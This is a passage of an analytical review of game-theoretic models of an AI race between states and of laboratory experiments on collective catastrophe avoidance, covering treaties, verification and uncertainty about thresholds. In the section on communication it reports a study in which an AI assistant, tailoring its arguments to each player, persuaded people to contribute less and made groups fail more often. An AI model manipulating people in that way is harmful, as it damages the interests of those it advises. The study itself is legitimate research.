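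The essay also points out that the type of game doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be. A side choosing whether to race against a rival that holds back faces no risk of losing either way. But the cost of losing does affect how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose the loser gets −*L* instead of −*W*, with *W* still 1, *D* 9 and *q* 20 percent. The required confidence rises from 44 percent when *L* is 1 to 62 percent when *L* is 3, and to 80 percent when *L* is 9, which makes defeat as bad as doom. Fear of losing to China, or to the United States, therefore cannot turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the better equilibrium much harder to reach, which is Jervis's point about exploitation.

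### Why rivals may miss the better equilibrium

If both sides knew they were in an assurance game, they might agree on restraint. In practice, each knows its own preferences better than its rival's. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how a very small doubt about the rival's preferences can make an arms race inevitable.

In the model, two states decide at the same time whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming, financial or moral, but not the other's. As an illustration, suppose a state loses 10 if it is unarmed against an armed rival and gains 0.4, before the cost of arming, if it alone is armed. Suppose also that its cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. The 5 percent of states with costs below 0.4 always arm. A state with a cost of 0.8 then arms too, because arming avoids a 5 percent chance of losing 10 and brings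 a 95 percent chance of gaining 0.4. With such states included, 11 percent arm, and the greater risk leads states with slightly higher costs to arm. The share rises to 18 percent, then to 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82, until every state arms, although almost all would have preferred that none did.

The spiral stops partway if states with low costs are rare enough. It is more likely to continue when states' possible preferences vary widely, which is a reason for concern about AI, where estimates of the danger differ so much.

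The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out a problem with talking as a remedy, which Baliga and Sjöström discuss. In a stag hunt between states, each state wants the other to hold back, whether or not it plans to do so itself. A state that intends to race will therefore promise restraint just as readily as one that intends to keep its word.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk works. States that are very keen to arm and states that are very reluctant both send friendly messages. States in between mainly want to match the other side, so they send hostile messages, which make the rival's response predictable. If both states send friendly messages, neither is in the middle group, whose fears would otherwise have spread arming from the aggressive few to everyone else. If aggressive states are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost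 zero. The remaining danger is that a friendly message comes from an aggressive state. In 1935, Hitler signed a naval accord that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, with no intention of keeping it.

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, concludes that trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Sending the signal must be too risky for a state that plans to exploit its rival, but not for one that wants restraint. In Kydd's later work, such a signal always exists, however suspicious the two sides are initially.

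Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested this theory on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. In each game, the computer gave each of two players either stag hunt payoffs, which made the player benign, or prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which made the player hostile. Players knew their own type and the probability that the other was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. They then played two rounds. The stakes in the second round were fixed, with payoffs of up to a dollar, and the stakes in the first ranged from a fifth of that level to double.

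As the theory predicts, benign pairs were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had intermediate stakes. At the lowest stakes, benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals, so a signal was weak evidence that its sender was benign. At the highest stakes, they sent nearly 85 percent, but few players risked cooperating. But players cooperated much less overall than the theory predicts. When initial trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at intermediate stakes.

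The players were students who risked a dollar or two and couldn't talk to each other, so those percentages don't apply to governments. But mistrust did more damage than it would among perfectly rational players, even though the experiment was designed to favour cooperation. Katzke and Futerman suggest that rivals could trust each other largely because each knows the other to be rational, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on that.

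### Leaders and laggards

So far the two sides have had equal chances, but Roussel and colleagues let one of them lead. Each state either races or pauses, where pausing means developing AI more slowly but with maximum safety. One state eventually wins either way. The chance of catastrophe is zero if the winner paused and 15 percent if it raced, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and in a catastrophe both states lose *C*. In the harshest version, the loser gets nothing.

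When both states choose the same policy, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead and σ controls how much luck matters. If one state pauses while the other races, the lead shifts by 0.15 in the racing state's favor. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formulas always produce a winner, so σ measures the role of luck instead.

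Their appendix gives the values of *C* at which each state would change its policy. Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning when both choose the same policy. With σ at 0.1, a state will pause alongside a pausing rival if *C* is above about 5.2*r* − 1, and it will pause even against a racing rival if *C* is above about 19.7*r* − 1. A state with a strong rival therefore needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it pauses. These thresholds divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds:

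- In Preemption, both states race.
- In Trust, joint racing and joint pausing are both equilibria, as in the assurance game.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.
- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.

The outcome depends on the size of the lead as well as on the fear of catastrophe:

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Equal states | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
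| 2 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

When the two states are equal, Trust holds for a cost *C* between about 1.6 and about 8.9. When one state leads by 0.2, Trust disappears. The leader then pauses regardless of what the laggard does once *C* is above about 1.4, and the laggard also pauses once *C* is above about 3.6. Subversion lies between those two values.

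When *C* is 2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both states pause. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62 percent of the time and avoids the risk of causing a catastrophe itself. By racing, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Because it would otherwise very likely lose, it accepts a 15 percent chance of ruin if it wins.

Each state already knows what the other will do, so better information about the other side would not help here. Jervis warned that a state with little choice but to cooperate invites its rival to demand more, and in Subversion the leader is in that position. However, the leader could offer compensation. When *C* is 2, the laggard would agree to pause if the leader promised it about a tenth of the value of winning, owed only if the laggard paused and lost. The leader would gain much more than that from the laggard's restraint.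 But the laggard would have to believe that the leader would keep this promise once it had superintelligence.

A smaller prize for winning also lowers the cost at which equal states enter the Trust world. If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, that cost falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. More luck has a similar effect, because cutting corners then does less to help a state win.

### Different views of the danger and the prize

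All these calculations assume that both sides assess the danger alike. If they don't, the less worried side decides the outcome. In the essay's model, with *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, suppose that Washington puts *q* at 5 percent and Beijing puts it at 20 percent. Racing is dominant for Washington. Beijing would hold back if it were 44 percent sure that Washington would too, but it knows that Washington will race, so it races as well. Uncertainty about Washington's view could be enough to make Beijing race. If Beijing thought there was a 60 percent chance that Washington put *q* below 10 percent, it could be at most 40 percent sure that Washington would hold back.

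Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but they argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is Western, and much of it dates from 2023 and 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, describes a different mood in Washington, where President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also finds that China still does not appear determined to race to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could provoke one.

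The two sides may also disagree about who is ahead. The same paper notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that believed it was level with the leader would pause at a lower *C*, if it trusted the leader to pause too. A leader that believed the two were level would need more assurance before pausing.

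Another difficulty is that the essay uses the same value of *q* whether one side builds or both do, but a side with no competitor could take its time. If building alone carried an 8 percent risk while joint racing carried 20 percent, building alone would be worth 0.2, which is more than the 0 from joint restraint. The temptation to break an agreement might therefore come less from the chance to rush ahead recklessly than from the chance to build carefully while the rival kept its word.

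Some people also value winning far more than these examples assume. One reader of the essay commented that the winner could shape the whole future according to its own values, which might be as good as doom is bad, and that an individual leader might see superintelligence as the only chance to escape ageing and death. If *W* is as large as *D*, joint restraint is an equilibrium only when *q* is above 50 percent, as Ash said. The essay's author replied that most government decision-makers aren't thinking about life extension, though the heads of AI companies might be. Few governments would value winning as much as the survival of their entire population, so the objection is stronger for companies and for any leader who puts personal survival first.

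Finally, a leader may be confident enough to prefer a race to a pause. In the essay's model, a side with a 75 percent chance of winning prefers joint racing to joint restraint if *q* is below about 5 percent, so it has no reason to make an agreement. For a side that is sure to win, the limit is 10 percent, which is also the value above which the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Above 10 percent, every side prefers joint restraint, whatever its chance of winning.

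A lead still matters there, because the leader gains more than the laggard from racing when its rival races. At a *q* of 20 percent, the side with the 75 percent chance must be 55 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, while the laggard need be only 29 percent sure. Roussel and colleagues find the reverse because holding back means something different in their model, where a leader that pauses will probably still win later. In the essay's model, holding back means that neither side builds superintelligence, so the leader gives up its lead for nothing. A treaty that slows everyone down should therefore appeal more to the leader, and a treaty that bans superintelligence should appeal more to the laggard.

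### Verification and reassurance

In an assurance game, an agreement needs verification more than penalties, so Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty on superintelligence to need little enforcement. They disagree with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that states must be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. They think the prospect of a ruinous arms race may be a sufficient deterrent. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

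How good verification must be depends on *q*. Suppose a state is at first only 30 percent confident that its rival is honest, and that inspectors always clear an honest rival but miss one cheat in five. After a clean report, the state's confidence rises to 68 percent. With *W* at 1 and *D* at 9, that is more than enough for a state that puts *q* at 20 percent, but not for one that puts it at 12 percent. The latter would need inspectors who miss fewer than one cheat in ten.

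Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely because inspections could reveal military secrets, but they think superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and states could keep the computers that train such systems away from those that run military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could provide further checks. They acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

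Reassurance can also come in stages. Jervis recommends dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word and loses little if it hasn't. Yoder and Haynes's results suggest that the steps should not be too small. A state that planned to race would lose almost nothing by keeping a promise to share safety research, so keeping it would prove little. A verified pause of a few months on the largest training runs would be more informative, because such a state would be reluctant to accept it.

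Penalties would still help deter a state that puts *q* below the critical value, and so is in a prisoner's dilemma. Since neither side can be sure how the other assesses the danger, a penalty for racing could also reassure a state that does not need deterring, by giving it a reason to expect a less fearful rival to hold back.

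## Threshold public goods and collective-risk experiments

Two rivals in an assurance game are safe only if both hold back. In a threshold public-goods game, only the group's total contribution matters, so some members can contribute less if others contribute more. Much of the evidence on how people play threshold games comes from laboratory experiments about climate change, in which the benefit is avoiding a disaster.

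### Why free-riding can backfire

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk social dilemma, an experimental game in which a group that misses a joint target risks losing what its members kept. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews this experiment and many that followed. In the game, six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They can't talk, but after each round they see what everyone gave. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep the money they have left. If it holds less, they lose all their remaining money with a probability they know from the start. Contributions are not refunded in either case.

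An equal share of the target is €20, or €2 a round. Suppose the probability of loss is 90 percent and the other five players give €100 between them. A player who adds the missing €20 keeps €20 for certain. A player who gives nothing has a 10 percent chance of keeping €40, which is worth €4 on average. Giving €18 is also a mistake, because it replaces a certain €20 with a 10 percent chance of €22. This player is pivotal, meaning that their contribution decides whether the group succeeds. Free-riding leaves a player better off in an ordinary public-goods game, but here a pivotal player who free-rides will probably lose all their remaining money.

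When contributions total exactly €120, the group misses the target if any contributor gives less, and giving more is a waste. Just meeting the target is therefore a Nash equilibrium, provided that nobody pays too much. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to give nothing, because no player can raise €120 alone. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) proves that the game has no other equilibria in which players choose their contributions without randomizing, as long as missing the target does not make the loss certain.

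The probability of loss also limits how unequal the contributions can be. If that probability is *p*, a player will give at most €40 × *p* to meet the target, because beyond that it is better to give nothing and risk the loss. At 90 percent the limit is €36, so four players could give €30 each while two gave nothing. At 50 percent the limit is €20, so only an equal split is stable. Below 50 percent, no division of the target is stable.

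### Results of the first experiment

Equal shares leave each player with €20. If nobody gives anything, each expects €40 × (1 − *p*). The two amounts are the same when *p* is one-half. Milinski and colleagues ran the game at that value and at one on either side of it:

| Probability of loss | Each keeps, with equal shares | Each expects, if nobody gives | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
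| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None |

If the players cared only about their expected earnings, the failures at 10 percent were good decisions and those at 50 percent cost them nothing, but the failures at 90 percent are puzzling. The economist Scott Barrett (2011), in *Avoiding disastrous climate change is possible but not inevitable*, explains them by the difference between private and collective incentives. The group does far better by reaching the target, but a player who expects the others to fall short does better by giving nothing.

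Pessimism alone is a weak explanation, though, because a player needs very little confidence to contribute. Suppose everyone must choose between giving €20 and giving nothing. Giving €20 leaves a player with €20 if all five others do the same, and with an average of €2 if any of them doesn't. Giving nothing leaves an average of at least €4. If anything short of full success means failure, giving €20 is the better choice for anyone who is more than 11 percent sure that all the others will give too. The failing groups had not given up either, since Hurlstone and colleagues report that they came close to the target. Their members paid most of the money needed for safety and still faced the danger.

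A more likely cause is that the players couldn't agree on who should pay. As Huynh and colleagues point out, a member who gives less than another can expect to end up with more, whether or not the group succeeds. Each player therefore has a reason to wait and see whether the others will make up the shortfall. A group that gives nothing for five rounds can still reach €120 if everyone gives the maximum in the last five, but a single refusal would then make it miss the target.

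Later groups have often done better when the risk was high. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) ran a five-round online version in which each round had its own target and an 80 percent chance of loss. Groups playing without outside advice met the target in an average of 3.75 of the five rounds. *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (2025) used the original target of 120, in tokens rather than euros, and groups in the basic version gave an average of 121.88 tokens.

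Practice may help, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (2021) describes a version played once a day for 28 days, with new groups each day. Each player had 100 points a day, and an equal share of the target was 50. With the same target, *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* (2024) found average contributions of about 51 points when the risk was 90 percent and 48 when it was 60 percent. Even at 60 percent, meeting the target with equal shares left each player with 50 points, compared with an expected 40 if everyone gave nothing. An average only two points short can still leave many groups below the target, and their contributions then give them no protection.

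### The threshold as a treaty's enforcer

International treaties usually lack a strong way to punish countries that leave them or break their promises. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, asks whether fear of a known threshold could enforce a treaty instead. In earlier models of climate treaties, each cut in emissions helps every country a little, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Barrett adds a catastrophe that strikes every country if total cuts fall below a certain level.

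Let *N* be the number of countries and *Q* the total cut needed. A cut of *q* costs the country that makes it *cq*²/2, and each unit cut anywhere is worth *b* to every country because it slows gradual warming. Missing the threshold costs each country a further *X*. If the others each do their share, *Q*/*N*, a country that stops cooperating will cut only *b*/*c*, the amount that pays for itself. It has no reason to stop if

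*X* ≥ (*c*/2)(*Q*/*N* − *b*/*c*)².

The right side is what the country saves by doing less, after subtracting the benefits it loses from slower warming. In one of Barrett's examples, there are 20 countries, *b* and *c* are both 1, and the threshold is 600, so each country's share is 30. A country that cuts 1 unit instead of 30 saves 449.5 in costs and loses 29 in benefits, a net gain of 420.5. The type of game depends on how this compares with the catastrophe:

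| Cost of catastrophe to each country, *X* | What the countries face |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | Avoiding catastrophe costs the group more than it is worth |
| From 50 to 420.5 | A prisoner's dilemma over avoiding catastrophe |
| Above 420.5 | A coordination game with a safe and a dangerous equilibrium |

In the middle range, all the countries would be better off avoiding the catastrophe, but each would rather let it happen than pay for its own cuts. The best stable treaty would have three members cutting 3 units each and the other 17 countries cutting 1 each, for a total of 26 of the 600 units required. Above 420.5, a treaty can achieve all 600 because the threat of catastrophe deters members from leaving.

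A larger catastrophe deters better in Barrett's model because a country that drops out of the safe equilibrium would bring about the catastrophe itself. This is not true in Tan's model, where a rival will create the danger anyway. Countries in Barrett's model can still end up in the dangerous equilibrium, but a treaty lets them choose the safe one together.

Barrett applies the same reasoning to Milinski's game with a 90 percent risk. Suppose all six players have a treaty to give €20 each, and one leaves. The remaining five could reduce their total to €84, knowing that the outsider would rather pay the missing €36 than risk the disaster. The outsider would end with €4 and the others with €23.20 each, so nobody has a reason to leave.

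This argument assumes that the treaty's members can commit before the outsider does. Barrett justifies the assumption by the custom that countries keep the treaties they join. If the outsider could commit first to giving nothing, the other five would be better off paying €24 each and keeping €16 than giving up, and the outsider would keep €40. A threshold makes it worthwhile for someone to close the gap, but the players can still disagree about who should do it. A group without a custom of keeping agreements would have less protection against a member determined to hold out.

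The argument holds even when countries are unsure how bad the catastrophe would be, if the expected loss is large enough, but it usually fails when they don't know where the threshold lies. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups of ten proposed a joint target, pledged individual amounts and then contributed. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, 80 percent of the groups avoided disaster when they knew both the threshold and the damage.

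### Unequal wealth and announced intentions

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) changed Milinski's game to study wealth and communication. In their version, 240 students played in groups of six with a 50 percent risk of loss. A computer chose everyone's contributions for the first three rounds. In equal groups it took €2 a round from each player. In unequal groups it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, which left the "poor" players with €28 and the "rich" ones with €40. After these rounds, the common account held €36 in both types of group.

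Half the groups could also make pledges. After the third and seventh rounds, players announced how much they intended to give in the rounds that remained, and the computer showed whether the total would reach €120. Nothing forced them to keep their word. The numbers of successful groups were:

| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

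Even without pledges, the equal groups did much better than Milinski's groups at the same level of risk, where only 1 in 10 succeeded. Barrett gives two reasons. First, each player had already spent €6 after three rounds, so completing the target was worth €20, while giving nothing more was worth €17 on average. Milinski's players had no such advantage. Second, the computer's contributions of €2 a round set an example that players could continue.

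Hurlstone and colleagues conclude from Milinski's results that people must perceive a high risk before they will cooperate. The comparison qualifies that conclusion, because half of Tavoni's equal groups cooperated at a moderate risk once success paid slightly better than failure. Still, €3 is a small reward for trusting five strangers. If each of them will either pay an equal share or give nothing more, a player should pay only if at least 70 percent sure that all five will pay. If their decisions are independent, the player must be about 93 percent sure of each one.

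Inequality adds a dispute about fairness. If everyone gives €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, a poor player ends with €14, the same as the expected payoff from giving nothing, while a rich player ends with €26 instead of an expected €20. If the rich gave €20 each and the poor €8, everyone would end with €20, but the rich would gain nothing on average from success. If the rich gave €17 each and the poor €11, both would be better off than if nobody gave. Without a way to discuss such a deal, only two groups reached the target.

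In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich largely made up for the earlier imbalance, so that rich and poor players each gave about €20 over the whole game. The unequal groups that failed raised €93 on average, with rich players giving an average of €12.83 each and poor players €18.17. When Tavoni and colleagues asked players whether the rich should contribute more in the later rounds, 90 percent of the poor agreed, but only 62 percent of the rich did.

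Groups that later succeeded were already giving more in the first round in which players had a choice. Rich players gave €3.17 on average in these groups and €2.06 in groups that later failed. Across all groups, equal and unequal, the averages for that round were €1.92 and €1.25. Early generosity may have reassured the other players, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the players' character, since a group with more cooperative members would probably both start and finish well.

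The effect of pledges is stronger evidence, because the experimenters decided which groups could make them. But the samples are small. If pledges had no effect on unequal groups, a rise as large as the observed one, from 2 successes to 6, would still happen by chance about one time in twelve.

These pledges may have worked partly because they were amounts of money, which showed the group whether its planned contributions would reach the threshold and who was offering to pay more. A simple promise to cooperate would show neither. Aumann pointed out that a player in a stag hunt wants the other to cooperate whatever its own plans are, so it might make such a promise without meaning it. Players in the experiment largely kept their pledges. For the last three rounds, unequal groups pledged an average of €32.60 and gave €31.80, while equal groups pledged €29.60 and gave €30.

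Other forms of communication can help too. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports a benefit even when players could express only their mood and expectations. But communication can also do harm, as Møller and colleagues found when they gave some players an AI assistant. When the assistant urged players to contribute more, the average number of successful rounds rose from 3.75 to 4.29. When it urged them to contribute less, the number fell to 2.54, or to 2.04 if it tailored its arguments to each player's attitudes. The effect of encouraging cooperation wore off after the first few rounds, while the effect of encouraging selfishness lasted throughout the game.

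### Who faces the danger, and when

Rich players were willing to pay more in some of Tavoni's groups, where everyone faced the same risk. In a 2013 experiment reviewed by Hurlstone and colleagues, Burton-Chellew and colleagues varied the risk as well. When wealth and risk were equal, 88 percent of groups reached the target. With unequal wealth but equal risk, 63 percent did, and when the rich faced a higher risk than the poor, 75 percent did. When the poor faced the higher risk, which gave the rich less reason to contribute, the figure fell to 13 percent.

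Richer players do not always contribute more. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* (2023) found that poorer players contributed disproportionately, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) found an unfair division of effort among players who started with €20 to €60.

Distance in time also weakens cooperation. Jacquet and colleagues, whose study Hurlstone's team also reviewed, offered players a €45 bonus that they would probably lose if their group missed its target. Seventy percent of groups met the target when the bonus was due the next day, and 36 percent did when it was due seven weeks later. No group met it when the money would instead pay for planting trees, mainly for the benefit of future generations.

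An early goal can help groups avert a distant danger. In a 2011 experiment, Milinski and colleagues told some groups that, besides meeting the final target, they had to raise €60 by the fifth round or risk smaller losses along the way. Among groups of only poor players, the share that reached the final target rose from zero to a third. Among groups that mixed rich and poor, it rose only from 60 to 67 percent.

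### Pledges that other players review

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own climate pledges, and others review their progress. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested this arrangement on 195 students in groups of five. Each player had 5 cheap chips worth 10 cents and 15 expensive ones worth €1, and each group had to decide how many of its 100 chips to contribute. The threshold was between 50 and 100 chips, but nobody knew where until the end. If a group contributed too few chips to reach it, each player lost €20.

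The uncertainty turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Once a group has contributed 50 chips, each additional chip lowers the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points. That reduction is worth 40 cents to the player who contributes the chip, who also gets 5 cents from a smaller benefit that every chip provides. An expensive chip costs €1, so the player loses money by contributing it, although it is worth €2.25 to the group.

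Players set a joint target, pledged contributions, and then contributed in two stages. In some groups they also graded each other, at different points in the game. On average, pledges fell short of targets and contributions fell short of pledges, with or without grading. Grading after the final contributions had the largest effect. Contributions in those groups were 19 percent higher than in groups without grades, and the average chance of disaster was 62 percent instead of 84 percent. With so few groups, chance could explain that difference. Grading at earlier points raised pledges but had no clear effect on contributions.

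Barrett and Dannenberg also compared the 11 groups that gave at least 75 chips with the 6 that gave 50 or fewer. Players in the better groups contributed an average of 12.6 chips in the first stage, compared with 5.8 in the worse groups. Only one of the 11 better groups had a member who gave five chips or fewer at that stage, while the worse groups had an average of 1.7 such members. One or two free-riders usually ruined a group's chances, partly because the other members gave less after seeing them free-ride. Some players made large pledges but gave little.

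Tavoni's players, who knew their target, kept their pledges much more faithfully. Breaking a pledge in that game could cause the whole group to fail, whereas here it only made disaster somewhat more likely. The games differed in other ways, including the number of rounds, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits Barrett's theory that a known threshold gives players a motive to keep promises that grades from other players can't easily replace.

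### The limits of the games

The stakes in these experiments were small. Tavoni's players earned an average of €17.23 for about an hour, and at worst earned nothing. Most of the players were students, and most of Tavoni's had taken part in at least three earlier experiments. Møller and colleagues recruited players online whose average age was 40, which makes it less likely that cooperation is peculiar to students, but their bonus was at most $2.50. People might take more care with a real catastrophe, but they might also find it harder to give up a large part of their wealth than €2 a round.

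*How well do economic games model collective climate action?* (2026), a review of 165 sources, credits such games with improving the understanding of cooperation by simplifying the conflict between individual and collective interests. In these games, a player who gives less keeps more money but gains no power over the others and no prize for finishing ahead, a simplification that matters especially for AI.

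If the player who gave least also won a prize, but a disaster would wipe out the prize and everything else they had kept, the prize needed to tempt a player to stop contributing would depend on the risk of disaster. In Milinski's game, with a 90 percent risk, it would have to exceed €160 to tempt a player in a group that would otherwise meet its target through equal contributions. That is eight times what each player keeps in a successful group. In Tavoni's equal groups, where the risk was 50 percent, a prize above €6 would be enough.

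## What happens when nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's players knew that €120 would keep them safe. A real group may know that a dangerous threshold exists but not where it is. This threshold uncertainty can restore the incentive to free-ride that a known threshold removes. Impact uncertainty, or not knowing how bad it would be to miss the threshold, usually has no such effect.

### Why free-riding returns

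Suppose ten players can pay into a common fund, and every player loses 20 if the total falls short of a threshold. When everyone knows that the threshold is 100, giving 10 each is an equilibrium, because a player who gave any less would save at most 10 and lose 20.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. The average is still 100, but the group can be sure of safety only if it raises 150, or 15 from each player. Everyone would still prefer that to losing 20. But if nine players give 15 and the tenth gives nothing, the total is 135 and the chance of disaster is only 15 percent. The tenth player saves 15 in return for an expected loss of 3.

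What matters is the width of the range, *w*. Inside the range, each extra unit lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*w*. That is worth 20/*w* to the player who gives the unit and 200/*w* to the ten players together:

| Width of the range | Worth of one unit to the giver | Worth to the group | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 20 | Coordination game |
| 20 | 1 | 10 | Dividing line |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
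| 200 | 0.10 | 1 | Upper limit of the dilemma |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Safety costs the group more than it is worth |

When the range's width *w* is between 20 and 200, each unit given is worth more than one unit to the group but less than one unit to the giver. Giving nothing is then the dominant strategy, because however much the others give, *q* units lower the chance of disaster by at most *q*/*w*, and that reduction is worth less than *q* to the giver. When the width is below 20, there is a safe equilibrium in which the players together give enough to reach the top of the range. There is also a dangerous equilibrium in which nobody gives anything, provided that a player would have to give more than 20 units to reach the range alone.

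For the group to want full safety, its total spending must also be less than the 200 it would otherwise lose. This includes spending on the units below the range, which add no safety until the total number of units enters the range.

Free-riding stops being attractive only when the range is narrower than 20, the most a player would pay to escape the disaster for certain. If the loss is *X* and a unit costs *c*, the dividing line is at *X*/*c*. The number of players doesn't affect it, but a larger group has more to lose from free-riding. With 100 players, the prisoner's dilemma would extend from a width of 20 to a width of 2,000.

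Impact uncertainty is different because the sudden drop at the threshold remains. Suppose the threshold is known to be 100 and the loss is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 30. A player who holds back one unit of an equal share still causes the disaster, saving 1 and losing 20 on average, as before. A player who dislikes risk has even more reason to contribute. Impact uncertainty would undo the safe equilibrium only if the expected loss were smaller than the player's equal share.

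### Uncertain damage and uncertain thresholds in the laboratory

Barrett and Dannenberg tested both predictions in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 students in 40 groups of ten. As in their experiment on pledge and review, players could contribute cheap chips worth 10 cents each and expensive ones worth €1 each, but here they had ten of each kind. Every chip contributed again paid 5 cents to each member of the group, representing the benefit of slowing gradual climate change. If the group missed the threshold, each player lost money from a separate €20 fund.

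In the version with full information, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the other three versions, the loss was uncertain (€10 to €20), the threshold was uncertain (100 to 200 chips), or both were. Players first made non-binding proposals and pledges, then all contributed at the same time. A computerised spinning wheel determined any uncertain values at the end.

| What was uncertain | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total given | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
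|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold roughly halved contributions, while uncertainty about the loss did no harm. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the other four still faced at least an 80 percent chance of it.

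This is because, once a group facing the uncertain threshold had given 100 chips, another expensive chip was worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the player who paid €1 for it (15 cents of reduced risk and the 5-cent benefit). These values match the row for a width of 100 in the first table.

Players also communicated differently when they didn't know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 percent gave at least as much as they had pledged, and each of the two failures came from one player who gave far less. When they didn't, at least three-quarters gave less than they had pledged. The group's best target in that case was 200 chips, but only about a third of players proposed it. In a questionnaire, players said they used proposals to encourage others and thought a lower figure would be more believable.

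Self-interest doesn't fully explain the players' choices. Purely selfish players facing an uncertain threshold would have given nothing, but only about 30 percent of players did that. A slightly larger share gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. Those ten chips cost only €1 in total, so giving them is weak evidence that people would make large sacrifices.

### How narrow the range must be

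If the theory is right, a small change in the width of the range should have a large effect near the dividing line. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this by giving groups ranges of different widths around 150 chips. In this game the dividing line is a width of 15.8 chips, which is €15 divided by the 95-cent net cost of an expensive chip after its 5-cent benefit. A range of 145 to 155, which is 10 chips wide, therefore falls on the safe side, but a range of 140 to 160 does not.

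| Threshold | Worth of a €1 chip to the giver, inside the range | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, for the chip that reaches the threshold | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that weren't guaranteed to avoid catastrophe each had at least a 30 percent chance of doing so. In the 140 to 160 version, no group avoided it. Individual behaviour changed less abruptly, since more than half the players in that version still kept their pledges. But a group needs nearly all its members to do their part, so a moderate drop in pledge-keeping was enough to make every group fail.

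This strongly supports the theory, although the experiment has only ten groups for each range. The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results so closely that they appear to come from the same groups, so the new evidence is in the three middle rows.

A vague warning may still be better than none. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg compared the 100 to 200 version with a game that had no threshold, in which chips brought only the 5-cent benefit. The threat of catastrophe raised the average group's contribution from 49 chips to 77. The extra 28 chips reduced the gradual harm, a benefit worth €1.40 to each player, but did almost nothing to prevent catastrophe, because nine of the ten groups facing the threshold were still certain to miss it.

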